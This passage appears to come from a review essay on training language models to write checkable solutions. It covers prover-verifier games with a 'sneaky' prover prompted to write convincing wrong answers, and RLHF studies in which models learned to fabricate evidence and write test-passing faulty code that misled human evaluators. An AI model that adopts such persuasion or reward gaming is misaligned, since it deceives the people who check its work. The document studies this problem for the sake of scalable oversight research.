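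The timing also makes this result hard to compare with the main human study. The main study sampled a helpful prover at the end of each round, when it was still mostly right, while the pilot sampled an approval-only prover when it was mostly wrong. The time limit and order of presentation differed too, so we can't tell from these two studies how much of the difference in human results came from the reward.

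### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

There is no known replication of the human test, and no known later study that trained for approval alone and had people check the answers. The closest follow-up is by Kim and Lee, but their reward also depends on which answer the model gives, and they ran no human experiments. The only human evidence on iterative Goodharting therefore still appears to be one pilot with ten people.

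*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) independently supports the finding that retraining makes a learned scorer more robust. It studies the equivalent process in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In each iteration, the current model writes pairs of answers, a judge picks the better answer in each pair, a reward model trains on those choices, and the answering model trains against the reward model.

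Their experiments used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the judge in place of people. The reward models used for training had 70 million or 160 million parameters, and the answering model had 410 million. In each iteration, the researchers collected preferences on 1,000 instructions and then ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran four iterations and repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

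Overoptimisation tended to decrease over the iterations as the small reward models came closer to the large one's preferences. The large model also scored the answers higher, although for most methods the gains diminished after three iterations. A small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth iteration in every configuration tested. This is broadly consistent with what happened to the verifiers in iterative Goodharting.

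Wolf and colleagues found that restarting from the base model in every iteration was robust, whereas other ways of starting often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Kirchner and colleagues were therefore probably right to restart the prover each round. However, Wolf and colleagues also got much better results from keeping all the preference data from every iteration than from the alternatives, which included sampling a fixed amount. Iterative Goodharting holds the number of solutions per problem constant, so the verifier gets fewer examples of old exploits as new ones are added. This may have contributed to the degradation when the verifier was a thousandth of the prover's size, though nobody has tested this, and results from chatbot preferences may not apply to grade-school mathematics.

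Neither result shows that the judge became better at judging. Wolf and colleagues use a large reward model as the standard of quality, so by construction it can't be wrong about which answer is better. Their experiment shows that repeated training can produce answers that this model scores higher. Human checkability concerns people, who can misjudge answers and may do so more or less often as the answers change.

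Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, measured whether training models to persuade a fallible judge made the judge more accurate. The judges were language models answering questions about long texts. In consultancy, a single model tries to persuade the judge with no opponent. Training models to be more persuasive in this arrangement showed no relationship with judge accuracy. In debate, two models argue against each other, and judges answered more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win.

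Consultancy resembles iterative Goodharting in that one model trains for a judge's approval with nobody to challenge it. It produced the same kind of null result on a different task and from a different research group, which makes it less likely that the pilot's null result was due only to chance or fatigue among its ten contractors. The evidence is still indirect, because a language model judged in place of a human, and because reading comprehension differs from mathematics in that a judge who doubts a claim about a text may be able to settle it by quoting the text.

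Other evidence suggests that rewarding persuasion can help people judge answers. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which Kirchner and colleagues cite, found that models optimised for persuasiveness, without correctness labels, could help both human and model judges. But that work used debate, where each side has a reason to expose the other's errors, and mainly concerned questions about a story, where debaters could support their claims with verified quotations. An approval-only prover writing a mathematics solution faces no opponent and gives its readers no such quotations.

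## Does it help to reward correctness and train a misleading prover as well?

A developer who knows the correct answers can leave out the verifier and reward correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues trained one prover this way for comparison. A program checked each final answer against the correct one, and PPO trained the prover to produce more solutions that matched. The prover became very good at grade-school problems, but its solutions became harder to check. They also grew longer until, at around 8,000 training steps, they hit the maximum length and accuracy dropped sharply.

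This reward is the same for clear and muddled derivations that end in the right number. Only the small penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged changes in the writing, and it wasn't enough to prevent them.

Contractors judged solutions from the starting model and from this prover after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps. They could reliably tell the starting model's right solutions from its wrong ones, but they were slower and less accurate with the trained prover's. OpenAI's figure of nearly twice as many errors refers to this effect. Accuracy fell most on problems that the prover couldn't reliably solve, which is a concern because those problems produce most of the wrong answers.

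### From yes-or-no questions to written solutions

Checkability training keeps the correctness reward, adds the verifier's score, and gives the prover a second job: writing wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. It adapts the prover-verifier game of Anil and colleagues, in which every question has a yes-or-no answer. The verifier tries to answer correctly, while the prover tries to get a "yes" whatever the truth is. If p is the probability that the verifier gives to an answer, their losses are

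verifier's loss = −log p(true answer), prover's loss = −log p(yes).

When the true answer is yes, the prover's and verifier's losses fall together, so training rewards the prover for helping the verifier. When the true answer is no, the prover can lower its loss only by misleading the verifier. A single prover is therefore trained both to help and to mislead, depending on the question.

Whether the protocol is reliable depends on the order in which the prover and verifier choose their strategies. If the verifier sees the question before choosing, it can in theory pick the right answer and ignore the prover. If the prover commits first, the verifier can exploit any information in its messages, so the prover does best by sending uninformative ones. If they choose at the same time, a reliable protocol is one possible equilibrium, but so is a verifier that ignores every message. Anil and colleagues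 proved that every equilibrium is complete and sound if the verifier commits first and the question appears only afterwards. Kirchner and colleagues use the verifier-first order for this reason.

Anil and colleagues also tested whether a verifier needs training against a misleading prover. They froze the verifier from their image task and trained the prover further against it, then optimised the messages directly. The verifier still rejected nearly every false claim. In the same test, a verifier trained only with a prover that shared its goal accepted every false claim. This is good evidence for training against a misleading prover, though only in toy tasks and only for neural network verifiers.

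A grade-school mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, and the prover chooses which answer to argue for. Kirchner and colleagues therefore assign the prover a role, prompting it to be helpful or sneaky with equal probability on each problem. Both roles use the same model weights. In the sneaky prompt, they present a subtle flaw as a study aid, tell the model not to point it out, and threaten negative feedback if the flaw is too obvious.

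### The verifier's loss and the prover's rewards

As in iterative Goodharting, the verifier trains first, on pairs of right and wrong solutions (z⁺ and z⁻). Its loss on a pair is

−log σ(V(x, z⁺) − V(x, z⁻)),

plus the same small penalty as before. If the right solution leads by two points, the loss is 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13, so training concentrates on the pairs that the verifier ranks the wrong way round.

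The prover then trains against this verifier. The researchers got their best results with a reward they call Signed Relative Convincingness (SRC). The prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem in one role, and the average verifier score for the batch is subtracted from each solution's score to give V′. The reward is then

V′ if V′ is positive and the solution fits the role;

−V′ if V′ is positive and the solution doesn't fit the role;

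−1 if V′ is zero or negative.

A right solution fits the helpful role, and a wrong one fits the sneaky role.

Under the alternative, Correctness-Gated Convincingness (CGC), a solution gets its verifier score as the reward only if it fits the prover's role. Any other solution gets −2, a constant chosen to be lower than practically any verifier score.

Suppose a batch contains four solutions to the problem about Shawna's father, with verifier scores of 1.2, 1.4, 0.2 and −0.4. Subtracting the average, 0.6, gives V′ values of 0.6, 0.8, −0.4 and −1.0. The table shows what each solution would earn, using the same batch for both roles for easier comparison.

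| Solution | Verifier score (the approval-only reward) | SRC, helpful | SRC, sneaky | CGC, helpful | CGC, sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and right (45) | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 1.2 | −2 |
| Plausible and wrong (75) | 1.4 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −2 | 1.4 |
| Muddled and right (45) | 0.2 | −1 | −1 | 0.2 | −2 |
| Absurd and wrong (12) | −0.4 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −0.4 |

When the reward is verifier approval alone, the plausible wrong solution earns the most. SRC and CGC both give the helpful prover the most for the clear right solution. The muddled right solution earns a small positive reward under CGC, but under SRC it earns −1, slightly less than the plausible wrong solution, so the helpful prover can't do well with a right answer that the verifier finds unconvincing.

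The same difference affects the sneaky prover's incentives. Under CGC, a sneaky prover can raise its reward from −2 to −0.4 just by giving an absurd wrong answer. Under SRC, that answer earns the minimum reward, and only a wrong solution that scores above average earns a positive one. In the experiments, the CGC sneaky prover quickly became inaccurate but was slower to become convincing.

CGC training didn't steadily produce stronger verifiers either. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed to succeed fell between rounds 1 and 3, and rose again only from round 5. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the two roles developed styles the verifier could recognise without checking the mathematics. They had tuned the mixture of solutions from different rounds for SRC, and they say CGC may have needed more rounds or better settings. They didn't test CGC with people because its training had gone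 worse, so it isn't known whether people would find its solutions easier or harder to check.

With SRC, the sneaky prover generally needed more steps in later rounds to write convincing wrong solutions. This could have been a side effect of sharing weights with the helpful prover, so the researchers also attacked the verifiers with separate models that had only the sneaky role. Those attacks became harder too. After round 0, none of them beat a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size within 8,000 steps. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size remained exploitable until round 4.

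### What does the theorem guarantee?

Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this game leads to a reliable verifier. Let q be 1 if a solution fits the prover's role and 0 if it doesn't, and let v be the verifier's score between 0 and 1. The prover's reward r(v, q) must satisfy two conditions:

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for every v₁ and v₂;

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂.

Any solution that fits the role must therefore receive a higher reward than any solution that doesn't, regardless of how convincing each one is. Among solutions that fit, more convincing ones must receive higher rewards.

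The theorem also assumes that the prover can be any deterministic function from problems to solutions, and that every problem has at least one right and one wrong solution. The verifier commits to a strategy first, anticipating the prover's best response. If neither can gain by changing strategy, their strategies form a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. According to Theorem 1, a verifier and helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they are part of such an equilibrium.

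The proof of one direction starts with a complete and sound pair. The helpful prover already writes correct solutions that score 1, so it can't improve. Suppose the sneaky prover writes any wrong solution, which soundness guarantees will score 0. It can't improve either, because another wrong solution would also score 0 and a correct one would earn less by the first condition. The verifier makes no mistakes on either prover's solutions, so it can't improve.

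At any equilibrium, the verifier's loss must be zero, because the verifier could otherwise lower it by classifying every solution perfectly. If the helpful prover's solution to some problem were wrong, the first condition implies that it could earn more by switching to a correct one. If its solution were correct but scored less than 1, the verifier's loss wouldn't be zero. The pair is therefore complete.

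Soundness holds because the sneaky prover would gain by switching to any wrong solution that scored above 0, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. If it currently writes a right solution to that problem, the wrong one earns more by the first condition. If it currently writes a wrong solution, that solution must score 0 because the verifier's loss is zero, so switching earns more by the second condition.

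The approval-only reward, r(v, q) = v, does not depend on q, so it violates the first condition. The proof then fails at the step that requires a helpful prover with a wrong answer to gain by correcting it.

SRC breaks the first condition as well. In the table, a helpful prover earns −1 for the muddled right solution and −0.8 for the plausible wrong one. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge this departure and say it helped training in practice. CGC satisfies the first condition if its constant is below every verifier score, yet it worked less well, so the theorem doesn't explain why SRC worked better.

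Real networks fall outside the theorem for other reasons too. Besides being limited in what they can compute and in finding an equilibrium, language models sample their answers at random, while the theorem's provers always give the same answer to the same problem. The theorem also assumes that the verifier anticipates the prover's best response, but in the experiments it learns from solutions written by earlier provers.

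### Is one message enough?

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) criticises the game of Anil and colleagues, in which the prover sends one message and the verifier decides. The game's equilibria match reliable protocols when the verifier never accepts a false claim, but not under the usual definition of an interactive proof, which allows some error. Under that definition, a protocol is valid if its completeness error (the highest chance of rejecting a true claim) and its soundness error (the highest chance of accepting a false one) add up to less than 1.

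Their counterexample uses the numbers 0 to 3 and the claim that a number is odd. The verifier always accepts message 1, and accepts message 2 with probability 5/8 and message 0 with probability 3/8. One of the prover's available strategies is to send 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones, which gets every odd number accepted. No available strategy gets an even number accepted with probability above 5/8. The errors are 0 for odd numbers and 5/8 for even ones, so the protocol is valid.

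This valid protocol isn't an equilibrium, however, because the prover can raise the chance of acceptance from 3/8 to 5/8 by sending message 2 for the number 2. Hammond and Adam-Day argue that an equilibrium can also be invalid, because the players minimise average loss and a very common question can outweigh errors on rare ones.

Ruling out soundness error also limits the verifier to checking claims in the class NP, roughly those with a short proof that a computer can check quickly. With some error and several exchanges of messages, interactive proofs cover PSPACE, the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Researchers generally believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

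Hammond and Adam-Day note that Kirchner and colleagues train only with the one-message protocol. The theorem of Kirchner and colleagues uses different rewards, so the counterexample doesn't refute it. But the theorem requires perfect completeness and soundness, which their experiments only approximate, and the counterexample shows that a guarantee for perfect protocols can fail for approximate ones. The limit on what one message can prove matters less for grade-school solutions, which people normally check by reading them once, than it would for work so complicated that a reader needs to ask questions.

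Hammond and Adam-Day propose a game with several exchanges in which the players' losses depend on the worst case, and prove that its approximate equilibria correspond to valid proofs. They tested several protocols on Python programs, half of which had a subtle bug, using GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. All the protocols made the verifier somewhat more accurate than training it alone did. Their own multi-turn protocols produced the largest gains, around 11%.

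Some of that advantage may come from how the lone verifier was trained. It became much more accurate, still without a prover, when some of its guesses were replaced with the true labels during training. The experiment didn't test people, so it doesn't show whether several exchanges would help a human checker.

### What happened when people checked the solutions?

In the main human study, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately over successive rounds of SRC training and took less time to label solutions correctly. By the end, the solutions were about as easy to check as the starting model's, and the prover was substantially better at mathematics.

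If people's accuracy at checking solutions rose over the rounds and finished level with the starting model, solutions from the early rounds must have been harder to check. The later rounds therefore improved legibility compared with the early ones, and the final prover is more legible than the one trained only for correctness, but it is no more legible than the starting model was before any reinforcement learning.

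The starting model sets a fairly high standard for checkability. The researchers had lightly fine-tuned it on mathematical writing that included human-written proofs and some GSM8K training problems, so its solutions probably resembled ones people would write. Keeping that checkability while the prover gets better at the problems is useful, especially as the prover trained only for correctness lost it.

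The written results give the direction of the human trend without its size or a significance test, but the sample was large enough to detect a modest change. If the 15,983 judgements divide evenly among, say, eight provers, each prover has about 2,000, and a difference of about 2.7 percentage points between two provers would be significant by the formula used earlier for independent judgements.

The results for the sneaky prover are weaker evidence because they come only from the pilot. The contractors judged its solutions fairly accurately at first and less accurately in later rounds. Kirchner and colleagues attribute this decline to subtler flaws, and GPT-4's ratings of small portions of each sneaky solution support this explanation. The average rating rose over the rounds while the lowest stayed very low, which suggests that more of each solution was sound and the errors were confined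 to fewer places.

One solution from late in round 3 contained obvious errors. The problem concerns Bart, who burns 5 logs a day from November 1 through February 28 and gets 75 logs from each tree, so he needs 600 logs, or 8 trees. The solution gives November 11 days, calculates 28 − 11 as 14, and later divides 70 by 75 to get 16.67, which it rounds to 17 trees. The verifier gave it a high score, though many people would spot at least one of these errors within 45 seconds.

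The sneaky prover's success at misleading people is a practical problem because it is the same model as the helpful prover, with a different prompt. A developer who released the helpful prover would also be releasing a model trained to write convincing wrong solutions. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky solutions to train models that criticise other models' work. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that training provers to mislead a weaker verifier could also produce systems that manipulate people.

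### Was it the correctness reward or the misleading prover?

The verifier behind these human results was about a thousandth of the prover's size, as in the iterative Goodharting pilot. A verifier that small relative to the prover can therefore support training that keeps solutions checkable, at least with the SRC reward. The null result for approval-only training is thus less likely to be due only to the verifier's size, but the two human tests differed in too many ways to be sure.

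Checkability training differs from approval-only training in that it rewards correctness and also trains the prover in a sneaky role, where it tries to mislead the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues report no human test of a prover trained with the verifier's score and the correctness reward but without the sneaky role. The improvement could come mostly from no longer rewarding the helpful prover for wrong solutions. It could also come from the sneaky solutions, which give the verifier better examples of errors to learn from.

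The toy experiments of Anil and colleagues suggest that adversarial practice is important for the verifier. Results from correctness-only training show that rewarding right answers isn't enough to keep solutions easy for people to check. Neither comparison isolates the sneaky role's effect on how well people can check solutions. An experiment could do this by training helpful provers with and without the sneaky role, matching them for accuracy, and giving their solutions to people in random order.

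### The verifier can be too small or too large

Training behaved similarly with verifiers between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's size, but it failed with much smaller and much larger ones. With a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the provers were weak. One round 0 solution to the problem about Shawna's father opens with repeated promises to define useful concepts, then multiplies 3 by 5 to get 190 dollars and ends with a total of 385 dollars. The evidence for poor legibility is limited to the samples, as the researchers don't report a human test at this size.

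With a verifier as large as the prover, the helpful prover solved problems well but its solutions were hard to check. The verifier also didn't become more robust over the rounds. The human data for this verifier size come from the flawed pilot.

Kirchner and colleagues suggest explanations for both failures. A very small verifier may be unable to judge solutions at all, so training against it would teach the prover nothing useful about mathematical writing. If the verifier is very similar to the prover, the sneaky prover may find it easier to predict the verifier's mistakes. However, they can't rule out poor settings, because here too they tuned the mixture of solutions at only one verifier size.

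These failures mean that choosing a verifier takes some trial and error. The large verifier is the clearest example because its prover solved problems well but wrote solutions that were hard for people to check. A developer who looked only at the prover's accuracy could have chosen this verifier without noticing the problem.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover remained less accurate than the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Kim and Lee put it at about 20 percentage points, with 60% accuracy after checkability training and 80% after training for correctness alone. The helpful prover's accuracy rose in later rounds, so more training might have narrowed the gap.

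A rough calculation shows how much the tax could matter. Suppose people check one solution to each of 1,000 problems. They misjudge 35% of the correctness-only prover's solutions and 18% of the checkability-trained prover's, and are equally likely to misjudge right and wrong solutions. These rates are hypothetical, but their ratio matches OpenAI's report of nearly twice as many errors.

| Out of 1,000 solutions | Correctness only | Checkability training |
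|---|---|---|
| Right and accepted | 520 | 492 |
| Right but rejected | 280 | 108 |
| Wrong but accepted | 70 | 72 |
| Wrong and rejected | 130 | 328 |

People would accept about the same number of wrong solutions from each prover. The checkability-trained prover makes twice as many mistakes, but people catch a larger share of them. Its rejected solutions are also more likely to be wrong, at about 75% compared with 32% for the other prover. Checkability training would therefore be most useful if someone could rework the rejected solutions. If people simply used whatever they accepted, the prover's extra mistakes would cancel most of the benefit.

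Kirchner and colleagues think their estimate of the trade-off may be too pessimistic because their prover had to solve the problem and explain it in the same text. They suggest that one model could reason in whatever way gave the best answers, and another could then turn that reasoning into a solution people can check. They could also have stopped correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but more legible, though they know of no principled way to decide when to stop.

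### Can a separate translator avoid the tax?

Kim and Lee tried the two-model approach. They first trained a solver, based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, for correctness alone. A translator then rewrote its solutions. In the faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's final answer, even if it was wrong. In the sneaky role, it received the correct answer and had to argue convincingly for a different one. A smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, learned to tell right translations from wrong ones. Kim and Lee prove that the equilibria of their idealised game correspond to translators that are both faithful and checkable.

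On 1,024 test problems, the solver was 57.0% accurate and the faithful translator 56.9%. A baseline modelled on Kirchner and colleagues' method reached 22.3%, and the original model scored 9.6%. Kim and Lee conclude that their method avoids the legibility tax.

The match between 57.0% and 56.9% shows that the translator copies answers reliably, as it did 99.8% of the time. Its prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, so nearly any writing style would preserve the solver's accuracy. The method avoids the tax only if people can check the translations, and Kim and Lee did not test this with people.

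Comparison with the 22.3% baseline also overstates the case for separating the two jobs. The baseline's prover had to write its solution straight away, while the translator could draw on reasoning the solver had already done. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this lack of prior reasoning could be another main cause of the tax. A fairer baseline would let a single prover reason privately before writing its solution for the verifier. They also changed other parts of the original method, including the models, the reinforcement-learning algorithm and the verifier's loss, and stopped the baseline at round 4. Their 35-point gap therefore isn't a second measurement of the 20-point tax.

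Translation raises a further problem when the solver is wrong, as it was on 43% of the test problems. In the idealised game, the faithful translator then has to make the wrong answer look convincing. Kim and Lee change this in training. A wrong translation that scores at or below average gets −2, while one that scores above average loses reward in proportion to its lead, for example getting −0.5 for a lead of half a standard deviation. The translator therefore does best when a wrong answer looks slightly more convincing than average, and never gains by making the solver's mistake obvious.

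Kim and Lee's own examples show why a human test is needed. In one problem, a library lends 42 books on one day and three times as many on the next, and the task is to find the total, which is 168. The trained solver's solution is easy to follow, calculating 126 books for the second day and then adding 42 to get 168. After eight rounds, the faithful translator calculates 126 and then writes "Answer: 168" without showing the addition. The sneaky translator gives the same two steps but answers 126. They present the faithful version as an improvement because it is shorter, but a reader would need to see the missing addition to tell the right solution from the wrong one.

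## What happens when the reward imitates human judgement?

Checkability training needs known answers to reward correctness. Chatbot developers often don't have them, so they use a reward model trained on human judgements instead. One might hope that this would make the chatbot's answers easier for people to judge, since the reward model's approval reflects the judgements of people like those who will read them.

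Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that RLHF made answers harder for people to check on two tasks. People approved more of the trained models' answers and made more mistakes in judging them, although the answers were barely more likely to be correct. A later critique found that on one of the tasks the models had too little information to learn which answers were right, so the result on that task may not carry over to ordinary training.

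### Three rewards

The experiment involves three rewards. The oracle reward (c in the earlier notation) is whether the answer is correct, which experts usually need unlimited time to establish. The human reward (J) is the verdict of one person with limited time. The training reward, which takes the place of v, is an automatic imitation of that verdict.

Wen and colleagues expected the training reward to reproduce the weaknesses in people's judgement. If people tend to trust arguments that include quotations, a reward model trained on their verdicts will learn to score quotations highly, the answering model will learn to supply them, and readers will then trust its wrong answers more. Kirchner and colleagues trained their verifiers on correctness labels, so those verifiers were less likely to have the same weaknesses as people.

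A model that learns to fool a reward model may still not fool a person. One earlier summarising system learned to score well on an automatic measure by writing barely readable summaries, a flaw any reader would notice. To mislead people, a model has to find tricks that also work on readers who took no part in its training. Wen and colleagues call the effect unintended sophistry because nobody instructed the models in this experiment to deceive people or rewarded them for doing so. The sneaky prover in checkability training, by contrast, was instructed to mislead.

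### Reading questions and programs

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers cut each question's four options to two, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The model chose an option and wrote an argument for it. The programming task used APPS, a set of coding problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

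The answering models were Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, each with 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 first learned to imitate 531 answers with arguments from an earlier debate experiment, and DeepSeek-Coder learned to imitate the reference programs. PPO then optimised each model against a training reward.

On the reading task, the researchers trained separate models against two reward models. The task-specific one learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments about QuALITY questions. The general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users write a prompt and pick the better of two models' replies.

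The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot to see how people checked programs. People wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The researchers therefore rewarded any program that passed the problem's two easiest tests, meaning the two that the starting model's programs passed most often. This reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one person's verdicts and another's. The oracle reward correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49.

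Thirty-five freelancers judged the reading answers, and they had the passage and three minutes for each answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers had already dropped candidates who did badly in a trial, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, never saw the same question twice, and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training.

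They rated their confidence that the answer was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Only 75% and 100% counted as approval, so "unsure" counted as rejection.

### People made more mistakes after training

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
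| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators whose error rate rose | 71% | 76% | 90% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, people judged the answers less accurately than a coin flip. Wen and colleagues computed the false positive rates only on questions that both the starting and the trained model got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed can't explain why the rates rose.

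The task-specific figures suggest that people also rejected more right answers. If about half the answers were wrong, a 24-point rise in acceptance of the wrong ones would by itself raise approval by about 12 points, but approval rose by only 6. This inference is rough because the false positive rates cover only some of the questions.

The researchers compared each evaluator's error rate on the two models to check whether a few easily misled people had produced the result. The increases were significant for both reading rewards (p = 0.003 each) but only just significant for programs (p = 0.049), which had ten evaluators.

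Carelessness doesn't explain the increase either. People used the full three minutes to check reading-comprehension answers from both models. They spent slightly longer checking the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, which were also more varied.

Three minutes is short for this task, though. A 5,000-token passage has roughly 3,700 words and takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. The evaluators could look up a quotation or skim for a name, but most could not have read the whole passage. The results therefore apply to people in a hurry, as do those of Kirchner and colleagues, who set a 45-second limit.

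### How the answers misled people

Both the starting and the trained reading models invented evidence, but the trained model's was more convincing. One question was about what redirecting funds to open-access journals would do. The starting model gave a loose argument about savings for publishers. The trained model gave long quotations with named researchers and estimated gains to the British and Australian economies, which Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. The evaluator accepted the wrong answer, citing the statistics as a reason.

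The trained model also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so looking up the quotation won't expose the error. Its arguments were also more consistent than those of the starting model, which sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, revealing the mistake.

The trained programming model wrote fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. Evaluators who couldn't follow a program relied on three to five tests of their own. Wrong programs from the trained model often passed all of these tests, while wrong programs from the starting model usually failed the first one.

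In one example, the starting model put the faulty logic in a short, separate function where evaluators could easily find it. The trained model wrote nested loops that passed every test the evaluator tried, and people judged its program to be correct. But that program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's.

Evaluators also looked for familiar mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these, partly because its code was better. But deeper errors remained, and evaluators could no longer use the familiar mistakes to spot wrong programs.

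On reading questions, evaluators also accepted wrong answers with 100% confidence more often. On programs, they made most of the extra mistakes with 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect flawed programs automatically with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. It did little better than chance on the model trained to pass the two easiest tests, although the method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code. A detector developed on a sneaky prover's solutions could likewise fail on answers that mislead people without anyone intending it.

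### Rewarding correct answers instead

The researchers also trained models on the oracle reward and had people judge answers to 160 of the 250 test questions. Correctness rose, which suggests the training code could work. Approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the imitated reward.

On the reading task, part of the difference may come from weak arguments. The oracle reward depended only on the chosen option, so the training did not encourage good arguments. Evaluators often found the model's arguments unconvincing and chose "unsure", which counts as rejection and so lowers the false positive rate. The programming comparison is better evidence because people became more confident and their confidence matched correctness more closely.

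In this experiment, the oracle reward harmed checkability less than a reward that imitated human judgement did. But rewarding correctness alone can also reduce checkability, as Kirchner and colleagues found with solutions to grade-school maths problems.

### What could the models see?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on the experiment and found problems in its code. Their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, mainly concerns the reading task. The human evaluators had the passage, but the reward models received only the question, the two options and the answering model's argument, so they could not check claims about the story.

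The answering model saw only the beginning of each story, because the code cut its input at 482 tokens, less than a tenth of an average passage. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages contained enough to answer the question, and it judged that they didn't in 86% to 88% of cases. If the answering model can't find the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, the answering model can raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively.

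Chandna and colleagues write that the original paper doesn't mention these restrictions. That is a little harsh, because a table in the paper's appendix lists the reward models' inputs, and the passage isn't among them. But most readers would miss the table, and the main text calls the set-up a standard RLHF pipeline.

In a rerun of the original code with the general reward, the training reward rose while correctness fell slightly, as in the original run. The trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time. The published starting model had already chosen B for 88.5% of questions. If A and B are correct equally often, a model that always chooses B is right half the time, and readers can't learn from its choice which answer is correct.

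A follow-up experiment gave both models the whole story and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take much longer inputs. The model also reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

Another run kept the new model and prompts but again withheld most of the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story seems to explain most of the improvement. But correctness still didn't fall as the reward rose. The switch to Llama 3.1 or the new prompts must have removed the original decline, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

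Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study. A model that answers 72% of questions correctly could still have become better at defending the 28% it gets wrong. If people accepted 70.2% of those wrong answers, the rate measured after training in the original experiment, about 20% of all the model's answers would be both wrong and accepted, compared with about 22% for the original starting model. People would catch a smaller share of the mistakes but still accept fewer wrong answers overall, because the model would make fewer mistakes.

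According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward models were intentional, because people checking answers in practice also have limited information. The first author added that human judges in an earlier debate experiment hadn't seen the story either. But those judges had quotations that a program had checked against the text, whereas the reward models had no way to verify quotations.

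The reply is reasonable as a defence of a weak reward model, since people often rate answers without reading the source. Hiding the source from the answering model is harder to defend, because a developer training a model to answer questions about a document would normally let it read the document. The reading results are therefore best treated as evidence about an extreme case, where the model can't learn the truth and the reward can't detect it.

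The programming results suffer less from these problems because the experiment's code cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions, and the reward resembled what human checkers did. The code also limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged denser code, which could account for some of the lost readability. The main weaknesses are the small number of evaluators and a reward based on only two easy tests, when a developer with the full set would probably use more.

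### Persuasion with and without an opponent

In all of these experiments one model argues for one answer and, unlike in debate, nobody argues back.

Early tests of debate with human judges found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who hadn't read the whole text saw one written argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments didn't help them choose. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments, but people still did about equally well with and without the arguments.

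*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports a better result from longer, interactive debates between people, many of them from a university debating team. The debaters had read a QuALITY story and could reveal short verified quotations from it. The judge hadn't read the story, but could ask questions and decide when to stop. The comparison was consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for the right answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy.

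Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which the human can't tell whether the model is being honest. The reading models that nearly always gave the same letter came close to this setup by accident, because they argued for whichever answer was labelled with that letter.

The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled. The researchers introduced consultancy in June 2023, four months into data collection, so judges may have had more practice by then. That practice would probably have helped consultancy, which makes debate's advantage more convincing. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, the researchers found no difference between debate and consultancy.

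The judges' errors suggested that greater skill might make judges less accurate in consultancy and more accurate in debate. In human consultancy, 52% of errors came from advisers obscuring the relevant evidence, which a better adviser could do more effectively. In human debate, 46% came from the honest debater missing a useful argument or piece of evidence, which a better debater would do less often.

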